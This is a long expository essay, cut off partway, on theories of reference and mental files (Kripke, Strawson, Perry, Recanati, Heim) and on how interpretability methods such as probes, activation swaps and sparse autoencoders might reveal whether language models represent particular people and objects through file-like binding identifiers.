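# Mental files, binding identifiers and descriptions: how language models represent particular things

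## Names, descriptions and the inside of a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Asked where Barack Obama was born, it answers Honolulu. Given the story "Alice keeps her bicycle in the shed. Bob keeps his in the hall." and asked where Alice's bicycle is, it answers that it is in the shed. Each answer concerns one particular person, so presumably something in the model stands for Obama while it produces the first answer, and something stands for Alice while it produces the second. Researchers who study the internals of these networks have begun to identify these representations. Their findings bear on the old philosophical question of what makes a representation about one thing in particular.

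Philosophers have two main theories of what makes a representation about a particular object. In reference by fit, it is about whichever object matches its contents, and in reference by source, it is about whichever object its information came from. The theories usually give the same answer, because information that came from Obama is mostly true of Obama. Goodman and Genone, in *Mental Files and Singular Thought*, use Obama to show how the answers can differ. A person can have a thought about the man himself, which stays about him whatever turns out to be true of him, or a thought about the 44th president of the United States, whoever that is. If John McCain had won in 2008, the second thought would have been about McCain.

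### Descriptivism and its two troubles

Descriptivism is the view that a name or concept is about whatever satisfies all or most of the descriptions that go with it. Recanati (2009), who opposes the view, illustrates it in *Singular Thought* with a friend called John. For a descriptivist, John is whoever has all or most of the properties that Recanati takes him to have, such as a certain look, a certain history, and having been in the same class as Recanati in certain years. Because any single description may be false, P. F. Strawson and John Searle proposed clusters of descriptions instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* quotes Strawson's method, which is to ask everyone in a group to write down the main facts about Socrates and then merge the most frequent ones into one composite description. The name refers to someone if a reasonable proportion of the composite is true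 of exactly one person.

In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke restated the cluster theory of names as a vote. Each property that a speaker believes the name's bearer to have counts as a vote for any object that has it, and important properties may count as more than one vote. The name refers to the object with most of the votes. If no single object wins, the name refers to nothing. Kripke thought the theory was attractive but wrong, and gave two reasons that have become standard.

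Kripke objects that the cluster theory gives the wrong result when speakers are mistaken about the person they name. Many people have heard only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Schmidt would then fit the description, so by the cluster theory these people have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke thinks they have been talking about Gödel and believing something false about him. He also gives real cases. Many people "know" of Giuseppe Peano that he discovered certain axioms for the natural numbers, which Kripke had heard were in fact Richard Dedekind's. Others think that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, which is a false belief about Einstein rather than a true one about someone else.

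The other reason is that speakers may know little about the person they name. Most people who use the name "Cicero" could describe him only as "a famous Roman orator", and someone might say only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something". Those descriptions fit many people, so the vote doesn't pick out one person, yet the speakers still seem to refer to Cicero and Feynman.

A descriptivist can switch to a safer description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness theorem". Kripke replies that if the public has corrected its mistake about Peano but one speaker still holds the old belief, the safer description makes that speaker's "Peano" refer to Dedekind. Worse, he argues, the description is circular, because if everyone uses "Gödel" for the man to whom everyone attributes the theorem, nobody has yet attributed it to anyone.

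These cases rest on judgements about what a name refers to, and people's judgements differ. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, discusses a paper in which Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in the story to refer to Schmidt. Stanley also points out that this was only one of Kripke's many examples, and the argument from ignorance does not need it. Kripke himself allowed that a description sometimes determines what a name refers to. The London police used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed the murders, and Urbain Le Verrier could have named Neptune, before anyone saw it, as the planet that disturbed certain orbits. So descriptivism may be true of some names and false of others, and there is no reason to assume that a language model handles "Obama" and "Alice" in the same way.

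According to the encyclopedia entry, information can be enough for someone to tell one bearer of a name from another without being enough to settle who the bearer is. "The Roman author" distinguishes Cicero the man from Cicero, Illinois, but it also fits his brother Quintus. Likewise, "the one whose bicycle is in the shed" distinguishes Alice from Bob but wouldn't pick her out from everyone else in the world. If a model never confuses Alice with Bob, that shows it can keep two people apart, but not what, if anything, settles who those people are.

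On the rival view, thinking of a particular thing means keeping a mental file on it, a representation that stores information about the thing and remains the same file when that information changes. Leonardi (2013), reviewing François Recanati's *Mental Files*, notes that the information need not be true. The file is about the object from which the thinker gains information, in the basic case through perception, so a file on Gödel that contains a mistake is still a file on Gödel.

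### How a transformer computes

To ask which picture suits a language model, one needs to know what is in there. Nearly all current models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the design in terms of one shared channel. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. The running sum at a token is its residual stream, and the vector that the model has computed at a given token and layer is an activation. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to an activation h:

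h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Because every step is an addition, researchers can ask what each component contributed to the sum.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each of several attention heads computes three shorter vectors from every activation: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys at the tokens it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mixture of values to the current token's stream. In a model that generates text, a token can draw only on itself and on tokens before it. So in the bicycle story, the activation at "Alice" in the opening sentence cannot contain anything about the shed, because "shed" has not come yet. Whatever connects the two must appear at "shed" or later.

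The other half of the layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one token at a time. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the Ws and bs are fixed numbers and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron multiplies the activation by its own row of W₁, and if the result is large enough, it adds its own column of W₂ to the stream. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", and an MLP then combines the parts so that the stream at that token more strongly represents the Golden Gate Bridge. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

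The fixed numbers in these formulas are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they don't change while the model answers questions. The model computes activations afresh for every text. The question doesn't say where Obama was born, so his birthplace must come from the weights. Barez and colleagues report a line of work, starting with a 2021 proposal by Mor Geva and colleagues, that treats MLP layers as a memory in which a pattern in the activation serves as the key and what the neurons add to the stream is the stored value.

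The shed comes from the context. Certain attention heads, called induction heads, show how a network can use information that training never gave it. In the sequence A B C A B, they raise the score of C as the next token. An earlier head has written at every position some information about the token just before it. At the second B, the induction head's query matches the position marked as following B, which is the position of C, and the head copies C forward. This works for arbitrary tokens, so the weights supply a procedure for using content that comes from the text.

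In practice, information from the weights and from the context mixes. Even for a name like "Alice", the weights supply associations, such as that she is probably a woman and may be the character from Wonderland. Conversely, a story may say that Obama has left his umbrella on a train. The activation at a later mention of his name could then hold both a fact from training and this fact from the story, added together in one vector. Separating them takes special tools.

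### Probes, swaps and dictionaries

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information off a model's activations. They might collect the activations at thousands of names, label each name as a politician's or not, fit a linear function from activation to label, and try it on new names. High accuracy shows that a linear function can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with being a politician. A powerful enough probe may even learn to compute the answer from unrelated information. To check for this last problem, John Hewitt and Percy Liang train the same probe on random labels, as Barez and colleagues explain. If it scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 85 on the random ones, most of its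 accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers have to change those activations. They can delete the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers get worse. Worse answers are some evidence that the model uses the information, provided the deletion did not damage anything else. If the answers do not get worse, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

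An interchange intervention is a sharper test of the same kind. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "Joe Biden was born in the state of" and "Barack Obama was born in the state of", then reruns the Biden prompt, replacing the activation at the surname in some middle layer with the one from the Obama run. If the model now continues with "Hawaii", the Obama activation carried enough information to change the answer. Researchers often report how much of the difference between the two original runs the swap recovers. Suppose the score of "Hawaii" minus the score of "Pennsylvania" is −4 in the Biden run, +4 in the Obama run and +2 after the swap. The swap has then recovered (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or three quarters, of the difference.

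This is good causal evidence, but it can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, which arises when researchers swap only one direction within the activation. That direction may combine a part that varies with the concept but has no effect on the output with a part that could affect the output but is normally inactive. Swapping along the combined direction lets variation in the first part activate the second, so the answer changes by a route that the model did not use before the intervention. Results also depend on the choice of prompts, the size of the piece that researchers swap and the measure of success, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026).

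Even a flawless swap experiment would not show whether a model represents Obama with a cluster of descriptions or with a mental file. If either contained "born in Hawaii", the swap would redirect the model's answer. The experiment therefore shows what the answer depends on, but it doesn't favour one picture over the other. That would take a case in which the person who best fits the descriptions is not the person the information came from.

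Unlike probes and swaps, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose in advance what to look for. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. This apparently happens because a model represents more concepts in its activations than they have dimensions. The autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that learns to approximate each activation h as Dz, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z is a list of strengths, almost all of them zero. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and too many non-zero entries in z. Each direction is called a feature, and with luck it corresponds to one thing that a person can name, perhaps even one individual.

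A feature that activates on Obama's name is a good lead but weak evidence of how the model represents him. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features come out the same. Frequent, clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary, which makes individuals hard to study because most are rare in the training text. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several, and a specific feature can replace a general one in some contexts, so that the general one fails to activate where it should. The absence of a feature therefore does not show that the model lacks the information. Training may not be the source of a clear feature either, since Lamsiyah and colleagues cite tests in which networks with randomised weights got interpretability scores similar to those of trained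 networks. To show that a feature matters to the model, researchers have to increase or decrease its activation and observe the output, though, as noted earlier, this may change the output through routes the model does not normally use.

### Two candidates for a file

These methods have turned up two things that might be called mental files. One is the binding identifier, a component of the activations that marks an entity and its attribute in the same text as belonging together. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) summarises the hypothesis that the model tags each pair and answers a question by matching the tag. Alice and the shed would share one tag, Bob and the hall another, and neither tag would outlast the text. The other candidate is the lasting representation of a well-known entity such as Obama, which consists of what training has left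 in the weights about him and what the layers add to the residual stream when his name comes up.

A binding identifier seems to be a label with hardly any content of its own. A model's representation of Obama has plenty of content, but it is far from obvious that anything in it acts as a label that would stay the same if the content changed. The evidence on both comes from file theory's account of what a file must do, behavioural tests of how models follow the people and objects in a story, experiments that swap activations, and studies of how models store and recall facts about a named subject, including subjects with two names. There is also a philosophical argument over whether a system that has only ever received text can get its information from Obama at all, or only from descriptions of him.

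## What mental-file theories say and what would count as a file in a model

The idea of mental files began with a puzzle about identity. Suppose someone has heard of an orator named Cicero and a writer named Tully, without realising that they are the same man. "Cicero is Tully" would be news to this person but "Cicero is Cicero" would not, although both sentences identify a man with himself. Philosophers call this a Frege case, after Gottlob Frege, because the thinker has two ways of thinking of one object and doesn't realise that they concern the same object. Frege took the two ways of thinking to be different descriptions. In the 1970s Michael Lockwood and P. F. Strawson instead asked how the thinker stores the information.

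### Strawson's cards and Bach's schoolfriend

Strawson (1974), in a passage quoted in Rachel Goodman's survey *Mental Files* (2024), pictures a person as, in part, a machine that keeps one card for each thing it can identify. If the machine learns that Caesar was bald, it writes this on the Caesar card. If it learns that Caesar loved Brutus, it writes a cross-reference on each man's card. But if it learns that Cicero is Tully, it copies what is on the Cicero and Tully cards onto a new card headed with both names, and throws the old ones away. This adds no entries and may even reduce their number, because the old cards probably had some in common. For Strawson, learning an identity means reorganising what one already has, so there is no need to look for a special fact that the identity sentence adds.

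The cards don't conflict with Strawson's cluster theory of names, because a card index only organises information and doesn't specify what makes a card stand for one man rather than another.

Kent Bach (1987) gives the example of a boyhood friend, Dick Holloway. Bach believes of Holloway that he lived three doors down the block, that he was in Bach's third- or fourth-grade class, and that he said the largest number was infinity twelve. To conclude that somebody in his class had this view about numbers, Bach has to take the beliefs to be about one boy. He could hold a separate identity belief for every pair of beliefs, but a hundred beliefs would then need 4,950 identity beliefs, and he finds it implausible that anyone's mind is so cluttered. He proposes that the beliefs count as being about one boy because they are all in one file. This is co-filing, which means storing several pieces of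 information as being about one thing without a separate belief that they are.

The appeal to clutter is not very convincing, since 99 identity beliefs are enough to link a hundred beliefs and a brain can presumably hold 99 more. John Campbell argues, more convincingly, that no number of identity beliefs would link them.

### Why sameness cannot always be a further belief

Take three of the beliefs about Holloway, with a different letter in each because nothing so far connects them:

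a was in my class.
b thought that the largest number was infinity twelve.
c lived three doors down.

The conclusion that a neighbour from my class had an odd view about numbers follows only if a, b and c are the same person. Adding the beliefs that a is b and that b is c doesn't guarantee this, because the added beliefs have terms of their own. Let a₁ be the term in the original belief about the class, and a₂ the one in the added identity belief. The addition helps only if a₁ and a₂ stand for the same person, and nothing on the list guarantees that. A further belief that they do would contain two new terms, a₃ and a₄, which would have to match a₁ and a₂ in turn. However many beliefs the thinker adds, nothing guarantees that the terms in the latest one match those in the rest.

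At some point the mind has to treat two pieces of information as being about one thing without a belief that they are, much as readers take a repeated letter on the page to stand for the same thing. Recanati, in *Mental Files and Identity*, illustrates this with a pair of arguments. To conclude from "Cicero is bald" and "Tully is well-read" that someone is bald and well-read, we need the further premise "Cicero is Tully". From "Cicero is bald" and "Cicero is well-read", the conclusion follows directly. Adding "Cicero is Cicero" as a suppressed premise to the second argument wouldn't help, because we would need more premises to connect its two uses of the name with the earlier ones. Laura Schroeter, whom Recanati quotes, compares this to Lewis Carroll's puzzle about logic, in which a reasoner who wants an extra premise for every inference never reaches a conclusion.

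The argument is strong, but it proves less than file theorists sometimes want. It shows only that something must encode sameness, and a descriptivist has a way to do that. "There is an x such that x was in my class and x lived three doors down" is purely descriptive, and it encodes sameness by repeating a variable. The argument applies to language models too. If a model combines two facts about Alice without using a shortcut, it must somehow encode that both are about the same person. So we should expect to find something in a model that binds facts together. The interesting discoveries are about what it is and how it behaves.

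Two of Recanati's students, Michael Murez and Gregory Bochner, have raised a worry about circularity. If a piece of information goes into a file because the thinker takes it to concern the same object as the rest, then a judgement of identity comes before the file, and the file can't explain how such judgements work. Recanati replies that the thinker doesn't do the sorting at the lowest level. A person's visual system bundles the information that reaches it from one object, without any judgement. Judgements of identity come later and operate on existing files. A neural network can clearly have a bundling process of this kind, whether or not it can make judgements.

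### Perry's cards and the passage of time

So far we have considered files only at a single moment. In "A Problem about Continued Belief" (1980), John Perry asked what it is to go on believing the same thing. In Goodman's example, I believe on Wednesday that the man near the bar is the dean, and today that the man at the podium is. Even if he is the same man, today's belief may not continue Wednesday's, because I may have failed to recognise him and changed my mind about who the dean is. Requiring the belief to keep its wording doesn't help. Someone who thinks "the storm will come tomorrow" on both Monday and Tuesday has changed their forecast. To keep it, they would have to think "the storm will come today" on Tuesday.

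Perry holds that causal chains link some of the entries in a person's mind at one time to entries at later times, and that entries linked in this way belong to one file. He illustrates this with a teacher who writes a card for each student at the table on the first day of class. One card describes the woman in the first seat to the teacher's left, who is blonde and short, was born in Ottumwa, studies psychology and is wearing a red sweater. Later that day the teacher erases the part about the seat and changes the sweater entry to say that she once wore a red sweater. At the next lecture he uses what is left on the card to recognise her, and asks her to confirm that she was born in Ottumwa.

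Everything on the card can change and it will still be her card, because its history runs back through each revision to the moment when Perry looked at her and started writing. An identity belief could not replace that history. If I think today that this is the person I was thinking of yesterday, that thought doesn't make today's belief grow out of yesterday's. Goodman adds that the causal chain between the two states of mind has to belong to a procedure meant to keep track of one thing.

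In later work Perry separated temporary files from lasting ones. Recanati quotes his image of a three-storey building. The bottom storey holds perceptions and buffers, which are new notions that hold information from a perception until the thinker identifies the thing, forms a lasting notion of it or forgets about it. The top storey holds detached files, which don't depend on any current perception. The middle storey holds wiring, with sockets hanging down and plugs sticking up. *Perry on Self-Knowledge* (Van Leeuwen, 2012) explains the wiring with a story. Perry, who has lost his memory, is sitting near gate 27A in an airport when a loudspeaker calls John Perry to the counter. He understands the announcement but stays in his seat. A stranger tells him that John Perry is a philosopher with a white beard who is sitting near gate 27A, and he still doesn't get up. He has one store of information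 on John Perry and another on the person who can feel the bench and see the sign for the gate. He exclaims that he is John Perry only when he connects the two.

He got out of his seat because he made the connection between the two stores. More description helped him notice how much they had in common, which led him to the connection, but it didn't change his behaviour by itself.

In how long they last and what they do, binding identifiers in a language model somewhat resemble buffers, and the model's lasting representations of well-known entities somewhat resemble detached files. But a buffer gets its information from a thing in front of the thinker, while a binding identifier gets it from a string of words, so we shouldn't assume that the two are about things in the same way.

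### Recanati's files

Recanati's *Mental Files* (2012) turned these suggestions into a general theory. What a file is about depends on the relation through which the thinker gains the information in it, such as seeing an object, holding it or hearing about it from others. He calls these acquaintance relations, or "epistemically rewarding" relations. His earlier paper, *(Anti-)Descriptivism, Mental Files, and the Communication of Singular Thoughts* (2009), lists the contents of his own file on Mont Blanc, which describes the mountain as 4,000 metres high, the tallest in Europe, not as high as Everest, and an example in the correspondence between Frege and Bertrand Russell. The mountain is in fact a little over 4,800 metres high, but the file is still about Mont Blanc.

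A descriptivist may answer that the description can include the relation. Perhaps I think of the mountain as "the one I am now looking at", which it fits whatever else I get wrong. Recanati objects that this asks too much of the thinker, since someone can see and touch the same object, and take it for two, without ever having reflected that they are seeing and touching. But in *Replies to my Critics* (2013) he accepts Krista Lawlor's point that people can be sensitive to how they got their information without having thoughts about it. A descriptivist can therefore escape the objection by treating the relation as something that guides thinking without being part of what the person thinks about. The two sides are then much closer than the textbook contrast suggests, though Recanati still holds that something must have this sensitivity, and that it is the file.

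He arranges files in a hierarchy. At the bottom are proto-files, which hold only information gained through a single relation. A person's proto-file on themselves holds what they can feel from the inside, such as the position of their limbs, but not their date of birth. Once the file can also contain facts learned in other ways, such as a birthday learned from one's parents, it becomes a conceptual file, which can be an ingredient of thoughts. This is based on Gareth Evans's Generality Constraint, the requirement that someone who can think that a is F must be able to think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception.

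A conceptual file may still depend on one relation. If I am watching a man cut his grass, my file on "that man" lasts as long as I can see him or attend to him, and then its contents move to other files. Encyclopedia entries, at the top of the hierarchy, require only that the thinker have some acquaintance relation or other to the object. The Mont Blanc file, for example, takes information from photographs, conversations and views of the peak, and persists when any one of these stops. Recanati thinks a person should have only one encyclopedia entry per object, since having two would mean they had mistaken one thing for two. This rule doesn't apply to temporary files, so a person can have both a file on the man they are watching and a file on Noam Chomsky while knowing that the man is Chomsky.

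Experimenters can use the Generality Constraint to test whether an identifier in a language model works like a concept. If the identifier can bind Alice to a place but not to a profession or a mood, it is closer to a proto-file than to a concept of Alice.

### The container and its contents

Recanati insists that a file is distinct from the information in it, as a folder is distinct from its papers. One reason is that the information may be wrong or may all change, as on Perry's cards. Another comes from a case that Peter Pagin put to him as a difficulty. A woman thinks she sees two moths flying around her kitchen and opens a file on each, but she is seeing the same moth repeatedly. Her two files have the same source, through the same kind of relation, and we can suppose that they contain the same information. She can still wonder whether one moth is larger than the other. If a file were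 just its contents, she would have only one file. Recanati accepts the description of the case and concludes that two files can be distinct without differing in any other way.

Some psychiatric delusions seem to separate a mental file from the descriptions stored in it. People with Capgras syndrome judge that someone is not, say, their spouse, while agreeing that the person looks just like their spouse. People with Fregoli syndrome take somebody to be a person they know even though the two look nothing alike. Sam Wilkinson, whose paper Murez and Recanati (2016) summarise in introducing a journal issue on mental files, attributes these delusions to mismanaged files, with too many opened in Capgras and too few in Fregoli. He thinks the delusions are much less outlandish if identifying a person and describing a person are separate operations. This is only one interpretation, and a descriptivist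 could presumably say that the patients give weight to unusual descriptions, but the delusions do show how much people's judgements of identity can differ from their judgements of likeness.

The best experimental support for the separation comes from research on vision. Psychologists use the term "object file" for a short-lived record that the visual system keeps on something it is tracking. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs, people saw letters in square boxes. The letters vanished, the boxes moved, and a letter reappeared. People named it faster if it was in the same box as before, and the design ruled out location as the explanation, so the benefit had moved with the box. The visual system seems to follow an object mostly by its path. If a yellow ball passes behind a screen and a red cup comes out at the right moment on the other side, viewers see one thing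 that has changed, even if they know there are two. Ten-month-old babies who see a red ball appear on one side of a screen and a blue ball on the other expect to find a single object behind it, although other tests show that they notice the change of colour. Murez and Recanati take these results as evidence that vision gives an object's path and timing priority over its looks. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn goes further and claims that vision picks out objects without any description at all. Santiago Echeverri objects that the visual system must first separate figures from their background, which it can get wrong. Extending these findings to files on Cicero or Mont Blanc requires a much larger inference. Murez and colleagues, in *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought* (2020), conclude that psychological data don't support one kind of mental file behind all thought about particular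 things.

Some writers doubt that the container is useful. Leonardi objects that we tell files apart by their contents or their labels, as we do on a computer, so a folder with neither would only keep its papers together. Andrew Woodfield objected that the file view makes concepts and beliefs parts of each other. My concept of Dick Holloway is part of my belief that he lived three doors down, but if the concept is a file, the belief is also part of the concept. Beliefs about two people are a problem too, because it is unclear whether the belief that Holloway lived three doors from Bach goes into the file on Holloway, the one on Bach, or both.

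Strawson had also offered a second picture that avoids these difficulties. It is like a railway map, with a dot for each thing a person knows about and lines for what they believe. A line marked "loved" joins the Caesar dot to the Brutus dot. A line marked "was bald" starts at the Caesar dot and doesn't reach another dot. Two beliefs are about the same man if their lines meet at the same dot. The dots have nothing inside them. Jim Pryor has since worked out a version using graph theory, and others have suggested that there could be filing without files.

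Whether we picture a mental file as a folder or as a dot on a railway map affects what researchers should look for in a model. If they searched for one location that held everything about Obama and didn't find it, that would count against a folder but not against a dot, which only requires that the facts about Obama, wherever they are, connect to a common label. The railway map keeps most of what matters in the theory, so it would be a mistake to say that a model must have containers to have files.

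### When are there two files and when is there one?

File theorists disagree about how to count files. Recanati starts with one file for each channel of information, because information that arrives through a single relation, such as one uninterrupted look, very probably comes from a single object. A person is therefore justified in combining it. But people often combine what they have seen with what they have heard, which suggests that information from different channels often ends up in one file.

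David Papineau thinks that Recanati posits too many files. Papineau argues that as soon as someone meets a thing, they open a single file on it that can last as long as they need it. He assigns the temporary, "that thing there" way of representing objects to the unconscious systems that guide movement and speech, and says it doesn't accumulate information. Recanati replies with an example. I am about to tell John that he gave a good talk yesterday when I begin to doubt that the man in front of me is John. Recanati says that I now need a way of thinking of this man that is separate from everything I know about John. Papineau can say that I open a second file of the same lasting kind and happen to discard it soon afterwards, so the disagreement may be only about wording.

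Goodsell (2013), in a doctoral thesis also called *Mental Files*, separates the question of what puts two pieces of information in the same file at a given time from that of what makes a file today the same as one yesterday. Goodsell considers about twenty answers to the first question and rejects all but one, which is roughly that two pieces of information are in the same file if the thinker can reason from them as though they were about one thing, with no further premise. Goodsell concludes that talk of files is unhelpful, because most of what it suggests goes beyond this condition.

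Goodsell's criterion is much more useful than Recanati's for work on language models. A purely text-trained model receives all its information as text, so counting its channels of information would make little sense. But an experiment can determine whether the model combines two facts without a premise that connects them.

### Five marks

Murez and Recanati list three components of a mental file: the file itself, the information in it, and the relations that determine what the file is about. Five marks of a file follow from the theories, and the first four concern only the file and its information.

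1. *The representation survives changes in its contents.* Perry's card could lose every line and still be the card on the woman from Ottumwa. In a model, researchers would change what a text says about Alice, or what the weights store about Obama, and look for a component that stays the same and goes on doing its job. A cluster of descriptions can absorb small changes too, because a candidate who loses a few votes may still win. But the cluster has no part that stays put while the rest is replaced, so changing most of the descriptions should leave a different representation. Names complicate the test. A descriptivist can count "is called Alice" among the descriptions, so the component should also persist when a story stops using the name and carries on with "she" or "the cyclist".

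2. *Two things with identical attributes stay apart.* This is the case of the moths. Two clusters with exactly the same descriptions are one cluster, so on the descriptivist view a thinker with nothing to tell two things apart should not be able to keep them apart. The trouble is that there is nearly always something. Pagin notes that a descriptivist can say that the woman thinks of "the moth I saw first" and "the moth I saw second", and in a text no two mentions occupy the same place. Aidan Gray argues that where names are concerned some difference is compulsory, because a competent speaker who learns something from "a is b" must associate information with one name that they don't associate with the other. So it isn't enough for a model to keep two identical characters distinct. It matters how it does so, and in particular whether the label that separates them amounts to a description such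 as "the one mentioned first".

3. *Attributes tied to one identifier combine without an identity premise.* This is what Bach's example and the regress were about. A descriptivist should expect two descriptions to combine if they share some content, or if the thinker also believes that the one who fits the first is the one who fits the second. On the file view a shared identifier is enough, even for attributes that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a story gives Alice a bicycle and Bob a hat. If an experimenter changes only the identifier on the hat, so that it matches the one on the bicycle, the model should conclude that the owner of the bicycle has a hat. No description in the story has changed, so the result would be hard to explain without an identifier that does the combining.

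4. *Learning an identity pools two stores.* When Strawson's machine learns that Cicero is Tully, everything on the Cicero card becomes available under "Tully", including facts that nobody mentioned at the time. (Recanati would connect the two files and keep both, but the information still becomes available.) A descriptivist would most naturally expect one more belief, that the man who fits these descriptions is the man who fits those, which the thinker then has to use each time as a premise. This is the least decisive of the marks, because nothing stops a descriptivist from saying that the two clusters fuse into a bigger one. It's a better test of whether a model organises its information by individual at all. A model that accepts that two names belong to one person, and then answers questions under one name as though it had never heard of the other, doesn't.

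5. *The representation is about the source of its information, and not about whatever fits it best.* In Kripke's story the file would be about Gödel, and a cluster that gives most of its weight to the theorem would be about Schmidt.

Researchers can test for marks 1 to 4 by intervening in a model, because each concerns how the model's computations, and hence its answers, change when something in the input or the activations changes. They cannot test for mark 5 this way. Imagine two models with exactly the same weights. One was trained on texts whose information goes back to Gödel. The other was trained in a world where the same texts go back to Schmidt, whom everybody there has always called "Gödel". Probes will give the same results on both models, and swapping an activation or deleting a direction will change their answers in the same way. But if a representation refers to the source of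 its information, the two models' representations are about different men. This difference lies in the models' histories, so experiments on their weights and activations cannot detect it.

Pagin raised a similar problem about people. Recanati had said that a file is supposed to stand in an acquaintance relation to something, even when it doesn't. Pagin objected that nobody can tell by examining a brain state whether it is supposed to have such a relation. Recanati replied that one can start with cases where the relation holds, identify what plays the role of a file there, and then look for other states of the same type. This method still requires looking outside the head, and Recanati agrees that which objects a person's thoughts are about depends on the world as well as on their files.

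An intervention can still bear on mark 5 indirectly. If nothing in the model stays the same when the facts about Gödel change, the model has no lasting representation whose source we could ask about. But a model that passed all the other tests might still have representations that are about whatever fits some privileged description, since Goodman argues that such files are possible. To decide between source and fit, we need to know where the training text came from, and we need an argument about whether text can connect a model to the people it mentions.

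A file may also contain information from more than one thing. Leonardi recounts Recanati's story of Peter, whose sister Jo loves playing in water. Somebody moves Peter, without his noticing, to a duplicate Earth, where he meets a duplicate Jo who dislikes it, and he concludes that Jo has changed. His file now has information from two people in it. Recanati holds that when Peter reasons in this way, his file refers to neither of them. Training text must often run together people who share a name, particularly obscure ones, and a representation that a model formed from such text would be in the same position as Peter's file. On Recanati's view it would be about nobody, even if the model answered questions about "him" fluently. On a cluster theory it would be about whichever person clearly fitted most of the descriptions, if one did.

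The question of source may not arise for Alice and her bicycle. Murez and Recanati compare files with what linguists call discourse referents, which a text introduces so that later words such as "it" or "she" can refer back to them. Like two files, two discourse referents can carry the same information and still be distinct. Many discourse referents, however, correspond to nothing in the world. For example, someone who says "I dreamt that there was a new President and that he called me" introduces one for the President, and "he" refers back to it, but there is no such President for the information to have come from. Likewise, if a researcher made Alice up for a test, there is no Alice to be the source, so we can look for marks 1 to 4 at most.

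## Tests of how models keep track of the things a text introduces

Linguists also have a theory of files, which began with a question about pronouns. In 1976 Lauri Karttunen asked when a phrase such as "a dog" sets up a discourse referent that a later "it" can pick up. "Arthur owns a dog" sets one up, so a speaker can go on with "It follows him everywhere". After "Arthur doesn't own a dog", the same continuation is odd. *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022) gives pairs of examples in which the choice of verb has the same effect. "Sue managed to write a book" can be followed by "It was a real page-turner", but "Sue failed to write a book" can't. Sentences about doubting that Michael baked a cake or wanting a pet rat don't set up a referent for the cake or the rat either. A negated sentence can still set one up if the speaker has a particular thing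 in mind, as in "Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote."

### Heim's numbered cards

Irene Heim explained this pattern with file change semantics, in a 1982 dissertation and a 1983 paper. A listener is like a clerk who keeps a file on the conversation, with a numbered card for each thing that has come up. An indefinite phrase such as "a dog" opens a new card. A definite one, such as "the dog" or "it", needs an existing card. In *Heim (1982): File Change Semantics and Anaphora*, a version of the theory for a computer proof checker, the update to the file is undefined if a sentence breaks this rule, so the sentence is neither true nor false.

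Formally, a file F has a domain and a satisfaction set. The domain, Dom(F), is the set of numbers on its cards. The satisfaction set, Sat(F), contains every assignment of individuals to numbers that fits the entries on the cards. (An assignment also covers numbers not yet in use, which can go to anyone.) A simple sentence φ, such as "x₁ bought x₂", updates the file like this:

Dom(F + φ) = Dom(F) together with the numbers in φ
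Sat(F + φ) = the assignments in Sat(F) that make φ true

A text updates the file one sentence at a time, and the text is true if at least one assignment is left at the end. For example, "A woman bought a dog. It bit her" is true in a world where Ann bought Rex, Beth bought Fido, Rex bit Ann, and there were no other bites. The first sentence leaves two assignments, Ann with Rex and Beth with Fido, and the second leaves only Ann with Rex.

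| Sentence | Cards afterwards | Assignments left for 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | none | any |
| A woman bought a dog. | 1: a woman, bought 2. 2: a dog, bought by 1. | Ann and Rex; Beth and Fido |
| It bit her. | 1: also bitten by 2. 2: also bit 1. | Ann and Rex |

"It" and "her" are definite, so they add to cards 2 and 1 instead of opening new ones. One assignment is left, so the text is true.

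For "John doesn't own a dog", the clerk tries out "John owns a dog" on a copy of the file and then throws the copy away:

Dom(F + not φ) = Dom(F)
Sat(F + not φ) = the assignments in Sat(F) that no change to the numbers outside Dom(F) would turn into members of Sat(F + φ)

If John has card 1, the dog gets card 2, but only on the copy. An assignment stays in the file if no choice of individual for card 2 would give John a dog. The file's domain doesn't change, so when the next sentence starts with "It", there is no dog card to update. This rule is slightly too strict. It never adds a card, so two negations shouldn't add one either. Yet in an example from *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a speaker who says it was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow can go on to say that "it" was away on the meadow.

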